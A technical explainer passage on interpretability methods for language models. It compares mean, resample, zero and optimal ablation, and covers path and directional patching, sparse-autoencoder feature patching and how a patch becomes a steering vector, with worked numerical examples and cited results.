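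In the best-known case, the IOI study, Wang and colleagues knocked out a component by replacing its output with an average over altered prompts, in which random, distinct names replaced the original ones. Because no name repeats in these prompts, the average doesn't indicate which name is the answer. It still contains what the altered prompts share with the originals, including the information that a name should come next. If a head carried only this information, the average would preserve its contribution, and the head would not need to be in the circuit. The 26-head circuit therefore describes how GPT-2 small chooses between the two names, given that it will produce a name.

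Later papers average over different sets of prompts and token positions. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) averages each head's output at the final "=" sign over 100 ordinary addition problems. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) takes a single average across all token positions in 96 IOI prompts. Li and Janson use 20,000 prompts and average each position separately, which preserves more information about the sentence. In the greater-than task, where every prompt follows one template, a separate average for each position retains nearly everything except the noun and the year.

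Averaging by position can go wrong when prompts differ in length. If only one prompt in the set is 25 tokens long, the average at position 25 is just that prompt's own activation, and writing it in gives the network information that identifies that prompt. Li and Janson avoid this by using one pooled average for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### Why mean and resample ablation give different answers

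Mean ablation writes in the average activation once, which takes less compute than resample ablation, which writes in many values and averages the results. The two methods give the same result only if the network after the site is linear or the effects of its curvature happen to cancel out.

Let f(r) be the metric in the receiving run when the site holds the value r, with everything else computed as usual. Let A be the activation on a random input, with average μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each pair of entries varies together. If M₀ is the metric without any intervention, then:

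- effect of mean ablation = f(μ) − M₀
- effect of resample ablation = E[f(A)] − M₀

Now expand f around μ, writing g for the gradient there and H for the matrix of second derivatives:

f(A) ≈ f(μ) + g·(A − μ) + ½ (A − μ)ᵀ H (A − μ)

Averaging over A removes the gradient term, because A − μ is zero on average. The last term becomes half the trace of HΣ, which is half the sum, over all pairs of entries, of their curvature times their covariance. So:

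resample effect − mean effect ≈ ½ tr(HΣ)

When the activation is a single number, this is approximately half the curvature times the variance. The formula is exact for a quadratic network and gives zero for a linear one.

The gap can be large in the tanh model. With b = 0, the metric is M = 4·tanh(a). If a is 0 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half, the average activation is 1, and the metric there is 4·tanh(1) = 3.05. The average of the metric is half of 0 plus half of 3.86, which is 1.93. The true gap is therefore 1.93 − 3.05 = −1.12. The formula gives −1.28, which is half the curvature at 1 (−2.56) times the variance (1).

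| Replacement | Average metric after ablation | Effect if a was 2 | Effect if a was 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | −3.86 | 0 |
| mean | 3.05 | −0.81 | +3.05 |
| resample | 1.93 | −1.93 | +1.93 |

On an input with a = 2, resampling makes the component look more than twice as important as mean ablation does. The resample effects of −1.93 and +1.93 cancel when averaged over both kinds of input, so the component seems to do nothing, although it determines the entire output. Mean ablation raises the average metric by 1.12 without giving the network any information about the input. Both problems come from averaging effects with opposite signs. A metric that measures how far each output moves, such as KL divergence, avoids the cancellation.

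The gap also appears when the output is linear in each component separately. An example is the "A and B" model, M = a·b, where a and b are both 2 on half of the inputs and both 0 on the rest. Replacing both with their averages gives 1 × 1 = 1. Resampling both from the same random input gives 4 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so 2 on average. Resampling each from its own random input gives 1 on average. An experimenter who resamples several components at once therefore has to choose whether to take them from the same input, and this choice can change the average result by a factor of two.

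Papers use "resample" in different ways. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses it for copying the activation from a matched altered prompt, which is ordinary activation patching. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) uses it for replacing the activation with an average over several altered versions of each input. By the argument above, this is a form of mean ablation with a separate reference set for each input.

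### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing, which uses resampling to test complete hypotheses about a network. A hypothesis specifies what each component represents, and hence which inputs should be interchangeable at that component. The experimenter replaces the component's activation with its activation on a random interchangeable input and checks whether the network still performs as well.

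Causal scrubbing uses replacement values that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is correct. In the adding network, the hypothesis was that location L holds the sum of the first two numbers. On the input (1, 2, 3), we could replace the value of L with its value from (0, 3, 8). The first two numbers add up to 3 in both inputs, so the output should stay at 6. An interchange intervention instead uses an input that should change the output, and tests whether the output changes as predicted. In causal scrubbing, components outside the hypothesis can take their values from any input, and the output still should not change. That part of the test is a resample ablation.

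*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) bases its method on causal scrubbing but settles for mean ablation. It reports that resampling the components outside a circuit was a much harder test than averaging them, even without the rest of the causal scrubbing procedure. It also lists Chan and colleagues' objections to mean ablation: it can put the network in a state that no input produces, change performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model may need. Based on early experiments, the paper judges the loss to be "not so bad".

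In its comparison with activation patching, circuits scored well more easily when the components outside the circuit took their values from a matched prompt, but these circuits were unsatisfying, and mean ablation led to much more complete ones. This is probably because a matched prompt supplies everything the two prompts have in common, so the circuit doesn't have to contain the components that compute it.

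### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could do on a task without a given component. They argue that an ablation can hurt performance by deleting information the model needs or by inserting wrong information, which they call spoofing. For example, a classifier that has to distinguish two inputs might rely entirely on one component. Without that component's information, it should assign a probability of 0.5 to each label, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Resample ablation instead writes in the value from the other input half of the time, which makes the classifier assign the wrong label a probability of 1, for an infinite loss.

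To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they look for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of r that minimises the average loss over the task's inputs

The loss is the KL divergence between the predictions of the ablated model and those of the original. No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than ablation with the best constant value. If r is random and independent of the input, its expected loss is an average of the expected losses for each fixed value of r, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them.

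In the tanh example with b = 0 and squared change as the loss, a* is 0.53, which gives a metric of 1.93, halfway between the two true outputs. The average squared change is 3.72, compared with 4.97 for the mean and 7.43 for zero or resample ablation. The mean activation does worse because the output at the average activation isn't the average output. Li and Janson point out that the mean would be the best constant under squared error if the network after the site were linear.

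There is no formula for a* in a real network, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They compared six replacements on IOI, ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small separately:

| Replacement | Average loss per component | Rank correlation with matched-prompt patching |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| mean over altered prompts | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
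| mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| matched prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |
| optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal loss was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. Most of what these methods measure would then be spoofing. For matched prompts, the median ratio was 89%, but the averages differ by a factor of eight, so the two methods must give similar losses for most components and very different losses for a few.

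The choice of ablation also changed the assessment of well-known circuits. Li and Janson used an algorithm to search for the best circuit of a given size among the 32,491 connections between components. Under mean, resample and matched-prompt ablation, it found circuits that were smaller than Wang and colleagues' hand-built IOI circuit and had 84–85% lower loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss, so the hand-built circuit looks close to the best possible. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, because people chose the hand-built circuit's components after studying the mechanism in detail.

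They also repeated causal tracing on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's tokens with a trained constant instead of adding noise to them. They then restored windows of five attention layers at the last token. The best window recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, against 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant shows much more precisely where the information arrives, and restoring some single layers had a visible effect on its own.

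A low loss doesn't prove that the component was unimportant, though. The constant carries no information about the individual input, but training can fit it to the task, and it may push the network into solving the task in a way it doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste capacity. IOI doesn't fit that argument well, because GPT-2 small has backup name movers for it. A component that always carries precise information may also have no neutral value, in which case some spoofing remains.

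The other drawback is the amount of computation required. The best constants depend on which other components are missing, so a search that removes connections one at a time would have to retrain the constants at every step. Li and Janson instead trained the constants and the choice of connections together.

### When the choice changes a conclusion

Most circuit papers report a faithfulness score, which measures how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common version, with mean ablation of everything outside the circuit:

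faithfulness = (M with only the circuit intact − M with everything ablated) / (M of the full model − M with everything ablated)

The replacement value enters this formula three times, so changing it can change the score even when the network's output is a plain sum of its components' contributions. Suppose that on some prompt the circuit contributes 2 to the metric and the other components contribute 2, while their average contributions on the reference text are 0.5 and 1.5, respectively. With zero ablation, faithfulness is (2 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.5. With mean ablation, the other components still contribute 1.5, so faithfulness is (3.5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.75. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned about this kind of dependence in their 2024 paper *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

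In a recent example, Van Breda and Acar studied a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit it. They searched for the circuit that produces each operator, judging circuits by accuracy. For the logarithm, the circuit had 50 components with mean ablation and 84 with their version of resampling. The mean-ablation circuit alone ranked "log" first on 66% of formulas, compared with 31% for the full model. It therefore does not match the model's behavior faithfully, and the averages written into the other components may be raising its accuracy.

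A patch can leave most of the relevant information in place if the replacement values come from an input too similar to the original. In the tests on sine, replacing every component that could be patched with its average always kept "sin" out of the model's top three choices. When the replacements came from the same formula with "cos" in place of "sin", "sin" was still in the top three 70% of the time because the two operators are so similar.

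Mean ablation had the opposite problem in *Thinking Sparks!*. Removing a set of reasoning heads this way lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50, but so did removing a comparison set of heads from the base model. The paper relies on zero ablation instead, partly because it separates the two groups better. Choosing a method for that reason is risky because it favours whichever method confirms the expected difference. However, the paper claims only that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

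Zero ablation can be misleading when applied to everything outside a circuit. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which looks for heads that handle a task across languages, found that faithfulness varied more with zero ablation than with mean ablation. In one Llama model, a comparison set of heads scored high on faithfulness when everything else was zeroed, yet removing those heads did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that the model has redundant heads, or that zeroing the other heads removed some interference.

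*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how well ranking heads by their individual effects identifies the backup heads in the IOI circuit. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one 0.5. The ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with Gaussian noise matched to the head's usual mean and spread, and 0.753 with the mean. The paper's own method, which measures a head's effect after removing others, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the four replacements. A better mean couldn't have fixed the ranking by individual effects, because backup heads do little until the main ones are removed.

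In some tests, the choice hardly mattered. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* studies a model that infers from examples that it should add 1 to every sum. Removing a group of heads lowered its accuracy on these altered sums to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each problem. Accuracy can't distinguish the methods when the effects are this large.

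Li and Subramani ran the broadest test, extracting circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They tested whether removing a task's own circuit hurts that task more than removing another task's circuit does. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, it did not. With one of their two search methods, the difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation. Across all pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two ablations correlated at 0.97.

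Circuits of individual neurons were specific to their tasks under both ablations, but the scores varied more between them. The same search method gave a difference of 29.4 points under zero ablation and 36.1 under mean ablation. The other method's circuits in the two Llama models looked clearly less necessary under mean ablation, with scores of 0.36 and 0.39 instead of 0.49 and 0.48. The choice of ablation doesn't change the broad conclusion, but it might change a comparison between two particular models.

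### Removing an effect and reversing it

Zero ablation and patching with a mean can also disagree because they test different claims. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, ran both on the same heads in Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to answer "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. The metric is the logit difference between the two words, and the count effect is how much this difference changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

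For a chosen set of heads, they zeroed the outputs at the last token and measured how much of the count effect disappeared:

removal = 1 − |count effect after zeroing| / |count effect before|

They then replaced the same outputs with their average over prompts with the other count, and checked whether the metric moved as far as it would if the count had really changed:

recovery = 1 − |count effect − shift caused by the patch| / |count effect|

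They did this in both directions, from 50 to 150 and back, and averaged the scores. A perfect set of heads would score 1 on both tests.

The removal and recovery scores can differ. Suppose M = g·c, where c depends on the count and g is a head's output, which is always 1. Zeroing the head makes M zero for both counts, so removal is 1. Patching in the head's average from the other count changes nothing, because that average is also 1, so recovery is 0. The head is necessary for the count effect but carries no information about the count.

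The reverse happens when M = 4·tanh(a + b), with a and b both −2 at the low count and both +2 at the high count. Component a carries the count, but b alone can produce nearly the whole effect, so zeroing a gives a removal of only 0.04. Replacing a with its value from the other count cancels b and brings M to 0, which is half of the full shift, so recovery is 0.5.

Pythia-410M shows a milder version of this conflict. Li and colleagues searched for heads with different weights on the two tests, and averaged the results over four ways of ordering the symbols:

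| Heads chosen for | Average number of heads | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| recovery only | 6.25 | 0.725 | 0.895 |
| both equally | 5.75 | 0.836 | 0.868 |
| removal only | 5.00 | 0.890 | 0.645 |

The heads that best remove the effect are a poor choice for reproducing it. A search that used only zero ablation would not have revealed this, because the heads it selected scored very well on that test. Weighting the two tests equally lowers the score on each only slightly, at least in this model.

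The difficulty of the task also varies with the order of the symbols. When all the Bs came first, a single head scored 0.906 on removal and 0.974 on recovery, though the count effect was small (0.24 logits). When all the Cs came first, the effect was 1.97 logits, and even 12 heads scored only 0.655 on removal and 0.759 on recovery.

In separate runs, Li and colleagues scored their chosen heads with eight different replacement rules and reported the worst result for each ordering. The lowest removal score was 0.81 with the Bs in front and 0.52 with the Cs in front, where the lowest recovery score was 0.57. The heads matter under every rule, but how much of the effect they account for depends on the rule. Checking a chosen set of heads against several rules takes far fewer runs than searching for the set.

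## Narrowing the patch to a path, a direction or a feature

Patching a whole attention head changes its output vector for every later component that reads it. If the model's output changes, the experimenter still doesn't know which later components passed the change on or which part of the vector mattered. Narrower patches, which are still exact interventions, can change the vector for only one later component or replace only part of it.

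### One connection at a time

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their IOI study to find out how one head influences another. The method takes a sender, which is a head, and a receiver, which is the query, key or value of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. It needs four forward passes:

1. Run the source prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the receiving prompt and save all activations.
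3. Run the receiving prompt again with the sender's output from step 1. Freeze every other head at its value from step 2, but let the MLPs and layer normalization recompute. Save the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the receiving prompt once more with nothing frozen, write the saved value into the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and read the metric.

Freezing the heads in step 3 blocks every route that passes through a third head. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits, including any part that passes through MLPs.

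Later work often treats MLPs as components too and patches single connections, or edges. Li and Janson define ablating an edge as replacing one component's output in the input to one other component, while leaving that output unchanged everywhere else it is used. This is easy in a transformer because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. To patch the edge from head i to component j, the experimenter adds head i's patch difference δ only to the input of j.

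Patching all of a component's outgoing edges at once has the same effect as patching the component itself. The component's output reaches the rest of the network only as a term in the inputs of later components, and both experiments change that term by the same amount everywhere it appears. Each later component in turn therefore receives the same input and computes the same output in both experiments, so the logits are also the same.

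The effects of separate edge patches may not add up to the effect of patching those edges together, as with patches on separate components. The four-pass method doesn't reproduce the whole patch even if it patches every possible receiver together. It saves each value from a run with the other heads frozen, so the value lacks any change that travels through a chain of heads.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths. A network with two layers f₀ and f₁ computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output, so an experimenter can treat each appearance as a separate input, using the source prompt for some and the receiving prompt for the rest.

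They used this to test the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If "Nathan" has appeared in a text, an induction head raises the logit of "athan" after a later "N". In the standard account, an earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, and the induction head uses this information for its keys. Its queries and values come straight from the token embeddings. In a two-layer model without MLPs, they kept only these paths into the induction heads and fed random text to the other paths. The account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths in which first-layer heads pass on information about the same few tokens raised this to 48.6%. Patching whole heads could not have revealed the gap, because it doesn't separate the paths into a head.

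*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for edges. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, patching one incoming edge at a time with the source activation. It leaves the patch in place if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a chosen threshold. On the greater-than task it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. However, the results depended on the choice of altered prompts and, in one case, on the order in which the algorithm tried the edges.

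### Patching along a direction

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a single property of the text can be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space that track a property. The projection of an activation a on a direction v of length 1 is the number v·a. A patch along v replaces this number with the one from the source run and keeps everything at right angles to v:

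a_patched = a + (v·a_source − v·a) v

Take a = (4, 3), a_source = (1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The projections of a and a_source onto v are 4.8 and 2.2, so the patch adds −2.6 times v to a and gives (2.44, 0.92). An ordinary patch would give (1, 2). Directional ablation instead subtracts 4.8 times v, which sets the projection to zero and gives (1.12, −0.84). Both edits along v leave the projection onto the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) at −1.4.

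The formula requires v to have length 1. A v of length 2 would move the activation four times as far as it should. To patch several directions at once, the experimenter puts perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of a matrix V and adds V Vᵀ δ, the part of the patch difference that lies in their span. If the columns span the whole space, this is the ordinary patch.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction by gradient descent. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used it on IOI to look for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. They patched between prompts along a trial direction v and measured the logit difference. If both prompts had the names in the same order, the patch should not change the model's answer, so they adjusted v to raise the logit difference. If the order differed, the patch should make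 the model choose the wrong name, so they adjusted v to lower it. The model's weights stayed fixed. Because training selects v for its effect, a large effect on the training prompts is weak evidence that v represents name order. They tested their directions on prompts with new names, objects and templates.

### The sentiment direction

In a well-known early case, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and the Pythia models (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023). They used prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", and negative versions of them. They looked for the direction with DAS and four simpler methods, one of which subtracts the average activation on negative adjectives from the average on positive ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine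 similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other, and close to zero with a random direction.

In Pythia-1.4b, patching along the DAS direction flipped the predicted sentiment on all the template prompts and on 53.5% of real phrases from film reviews. Patching along the difference of averages flipped it on 81.8% of the template prompts and 17.4% of the real phrases. Adding dimensions to DAS lowered its rate on the real phrases, to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three, probably because the extra dimensions let it fit details of the templates.

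The ablation used reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS direction at every token and layer lowered the logit difference by 71% and accuracy to 62%. Since guessing would score 50%, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%. This control is easy to pass, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions captures very little of the variance. A harder control would have removed a direction with as much variance as the sentiment direction.

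Removing the direction only at commas lowered the logit difference by 18% and accuracy by 18 points. Replacing the entire activation at the commas with its average had nearly the same effect (17% and 19 points). Most of what the commas contribute to this task therefore seems to lie along that direction, even though commas have no sentiment of their own.

### A direction the model may not use

A patch along v works only if the projection on v differs between the two runs and the rest of the network responds to movement along v. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. Along the first, called disconnected, the activation differs between the runs, but the difference has no effect downstream. Movement along the second, called dormant, could change the output, but the activation hardly varies along it on real inputs. A patch along the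 sum of the two uses the variation in the disconnected direction to push the activation along the dormant one.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs its input x. The hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so only the third unit normally carries the signal. If the receiving input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which weights the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the source's value, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. No input produces this hidden state, a problem that many ablations share.

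In GPT-2 small, each MLP's second matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues therefore split a learned direction into a part that the matrix maps to zero and a part that affects its output, and patched along the second part alone. On the IOI name-order task, they measured the share of the original logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100% means that the wrong name gets a higher logit than the correct one.

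| What the patch replaces | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its unreadable part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. No direction in the residual stream is unreadable to every later component, so there the researchers counted a part as readable if the name movers' queries can read it. They even found an effective direction among the MLP's neurons after replacing its weights with random ones, which makes it hard to believe that such a direction reveals something the model learned.

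Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They saw no reason why a good explanation should avoid directions that later components ignore, since activations in any real network vary along such directions. They argued that even the third unit of the toy network fails the test. Removing the part that later components ignore turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along this vector gives an output of only 1.8, which is 20% of the effect.

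The 20% comes from using a vector shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer and both vectors have the same component along it. The toy network is too small to show whether the test works.

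Their objections to the experiments are more persuasive. The MLP direction flipped the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, compared with about 70% for their own direction in the residual stream, and they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also note that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in their factual-recall experiment on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one known answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

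The second objection doesn't apply to IOI, where the test prompts were new. In answer to the first, Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes half the logit difference, even if this rarely flips the answer. This is a fair defence of the metric. Many circuit studies rely on logit difference, and anyone who did so here could have taken the MLP direction for part of the mechanism. The −8% from patching the whole MLP suggests that it isn't. The direction does control the output, as Wu and colleagues insist, but that alone doesn't show the model uses it on ordinary prompts.

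### Patching a feature

DAS needs a hypothesis about what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides directions without one. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list:

a = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here the f's are feature activations, most of them zero; b is a constant vector; and ε is the error, the part of a that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

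A feature patch replaces one f with its value from the source run. Suppose a = (4, 3) and the SAE reconstructs it as (3.8, 3.1), so the error ε is (0.2, −0.1). The patch lowers a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) from 5 to 2. Adding only this change to a gives (2.2, 0.6). Replacing a with the decoded edited features gives (2.0, 0.7), because this also removes the error, which would happen even if no feature had changed. For this reason *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which edits features in a vision model, keeps the original activation and adds only the change.

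Removing a feature is different from removing its direction. Setting the feature to zero subtracts 5 times its direction and leaves (1, −1), whereas directional ablation gave (1.12, −0.84). The results differ because the SAE's value for a feature is generally not the projection on its direction, since the other features, the constant and the error can also have components along that direction.

The two runs also have different errors, so patching every feature doesn't reproduce the source run. Marks and colleagues therefore treat each error as a component that can be patched or ablated like a feature. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and errors accounted for most of the model's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They warn that the comparison isn't fair, because each error is a whole vector. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely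 disrupted the model.

Feature ablation can still be useful when the reconstruction is incomplete. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data where gender perfectly predicted the profession. A person then picked out the features that seemed irrelevant to the profession, and ablating them raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%.

### From heads to edges to features

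GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 edges. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input can receive the token embedding and the outputs of all 12 heads and the MLP in every earlier layer. This gives 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 lead into MLPs and 157 into the logits. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the total. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes the same quadratic growth in speech models. The number of whole paths grows faster. Even if all the heads in a layer count as one unit, each added layer multiplies the number of paths by four, because a path can go through or around the attention block and then through or around the MLP.

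*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, rather than testing them one by one. Running the method on a model with 13 billion parameters took 32 H100 GPUs. According to the paper, circuits in large models can still have hundreds of edges, too many to interpret easily.

Features are even more numerous. Marks and colleagues trained three SAEs for each of Pythia-70M's six layers, each with 64 times as many features as the model's 512 dimensions. That makes 589,824 features at every token position, in a model smaller than GPT-2 small. There are far more possible edges between features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) writes the residual stream as the sum of all earlier features and errors, so any earlier feature may connect to any later one. In Pythia-70M, that would allow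 up to about 160 billion pairs.

Most features are zero in both runs and need no patch. In models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, Li and Subramani found that about 10,700 to 31,100 features differed between the two prompts in a pair. Measuring each feature's effect exactly over 500 pairs would take 5 to 16 million patched runs, compared with 72,000 for the attention heads in GPT-2 small. Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead.

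## Turning a patch into a steering vector

An activation patch needs a matching source run for every prompt, so it is impractical for changing how a model responds to prompts that aren't known in advance. Steering replaces the source run with a single vector, which the experimenter computes beforehand and adds to the activations on any new prompt.

### From one patch to a reusable vector

The derivation takes three moves. The first is to write the patch as an addition, a + δ.

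The second is to average δ over many pairs of prompts that differ in the same respect:

v = average of δ = (average of a_source) − (average of a)

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes prompt pairs that would suit English-to-Spanish translation. The source prompt lists ten English words with their translations, followed by a new word. The receiving prompt has the same words with the translations shuffled, so that "dog" might go with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The patch difference from one pair reflects both the change from shuffled translations to correct ones and the particular word at the end. Averaging over many words should cancel most of the word-specific part. The right-hand side of the formula shows that the two sets of prompts no longer have to match one to one. They only need a site in common, usually the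 last token.

The third step is to add the average patch difference v, scaled by a coefficient λ, to the activation a on a new prompt, giving a + λv. The coefficient sets the strength of the intervention. Setting λ = 1 adds the average difference unscaled, and a negative λ shifts the activation in the opposite direction.

Steering adds to a value instead of replacing it, so the result still depends on the starting value. In the tanh model, M = 4·tanh(a + b), suppose b = 0 and the source value of a is 2. On a prompt where a = 0, adding 2 reproduces the patch, and M rises to 3.86. If a is already 2, the patch would change nothing, but adding 2 gives a = 4. M barely changes, from 3.86 to 4.00, because tanh is nearly flat in that range. But any other component that reads a now receives 4 instead of 2, and values outside the usual range can themselves disrupt the model.

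The averaged vector also no longer matches each prompt's own patch difference. If patching sets a value to 2, and half of the prompts start at 0 and half at 2, their patch differences are 2 and 0, and the average is 1. Adding that average moves the first half to 1 and the second half to 3, so no prompt ends up at 2. Doubling the coefficient brings the first half to 2 but moves the second half to 4.

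When activations are vectors, the patch differences can also point in different directions. Their average v is the closest single vector to all of them in squared distance, and what it misses is their spread:

average of |δ − v|² = average of |δ|² − |v|²

Suppose every δ has length 1 and the average cosine similarity between two of them is 0.25. With many pairs, v has length about √0.25 = 0.5, and its average cosine similarity with the individual differences is also 0.5. A cosine similarity of 0.5 means that v accounts for only a quarter of the squared length of a typical patch difference.

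### Methods that make some of the moves

Activation addition uses a single pair of prompts instead of averaging over many. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same number of tokens. They subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer, multiply the difference by a coefficient, and add the result to the activations on a new prompt. Their model originally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A single pair is quick to try, but the difference contains everything that distinguishes the two words, not just their sentiment.

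Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the activation differences over a dataset of prompt pairs and adds the result to the model's activations, scaled by a coefficient. The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues got by subtracting average activations is the same kind of vector.

Function vectors and task vectors both try to compress the examples in a prompt into one vector, so that the model can do the task without them. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, write the two methods as one formula:

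new activation = α × old activation + λ × v

To build a function vector, Todd and colleagues (2024) choose attention heads by patching. On prompts with uninformative examples, they replace one head's output with its average over prompts with correct examples and measure how far the right answer recovers. They then sum the averages of the best heads and add the sum to the residual stream with α = 1. Because they subtract nothing, the vector contains everything those heads output on average, including any part unrelated to the task.

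For task vectors, α is 0. Hendel and colleagues (2023) take the residual stream at one layer from a prompt with examples and write it over the residual stream of a new prompt without examples. This is an activation patch, except that the source prompt ends in a different question.

| Method | What goes into the vector | Average over prompts? | How it enters the new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| activation addition | difference between two prompts | no | added |
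| contrastive activation addition | differences between paired prompts | yes | added |
| function vector | outputs of selected heads | yes | added |
| task vector | residual stream at one layer | no | replaces the old value |

Papers use these names inconsistently. For example, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) uses "function vector" for the average activation on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts without them, which is closer to contrastive activation addition.

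Activation scaling makes the added vector depend on the prompt again. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) replaces an activation a with a(1 + βs), where s is a number learned for each site and β sets the strength and sign. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this requires learning 912 numbers, compared with 1,459,200 for a separate steering vector at every layer and token. On two simple tasks, one of them IOI, scaling worked about as well as the learned vectors. Scaling can strengthen, weaken or reverse what an activation already contains, but it can't add anything new at that site.

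Chang and Yasin (2025), in *Fusion Steering*, compute a separate vector for each question. They run the model on the question with the right answer and an explanation, and average the activations over the answer and explanation to get h. They then subtract m, the average activation over the tokens of the question alone. Their formula for blending the steered activation with the original activation, a, simplifies to a + αγ(h − m), so the two strengths they tune, α and γ, matter only through their product. With separate strengths for early, middle and late layers, a model with 2 billion parameters correctly answered 13.1% of 260 questions it had previously got wrong. This score is low, given that the method uses the right answers both to build the vectors and to choose the strengths.

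### Steering as transport

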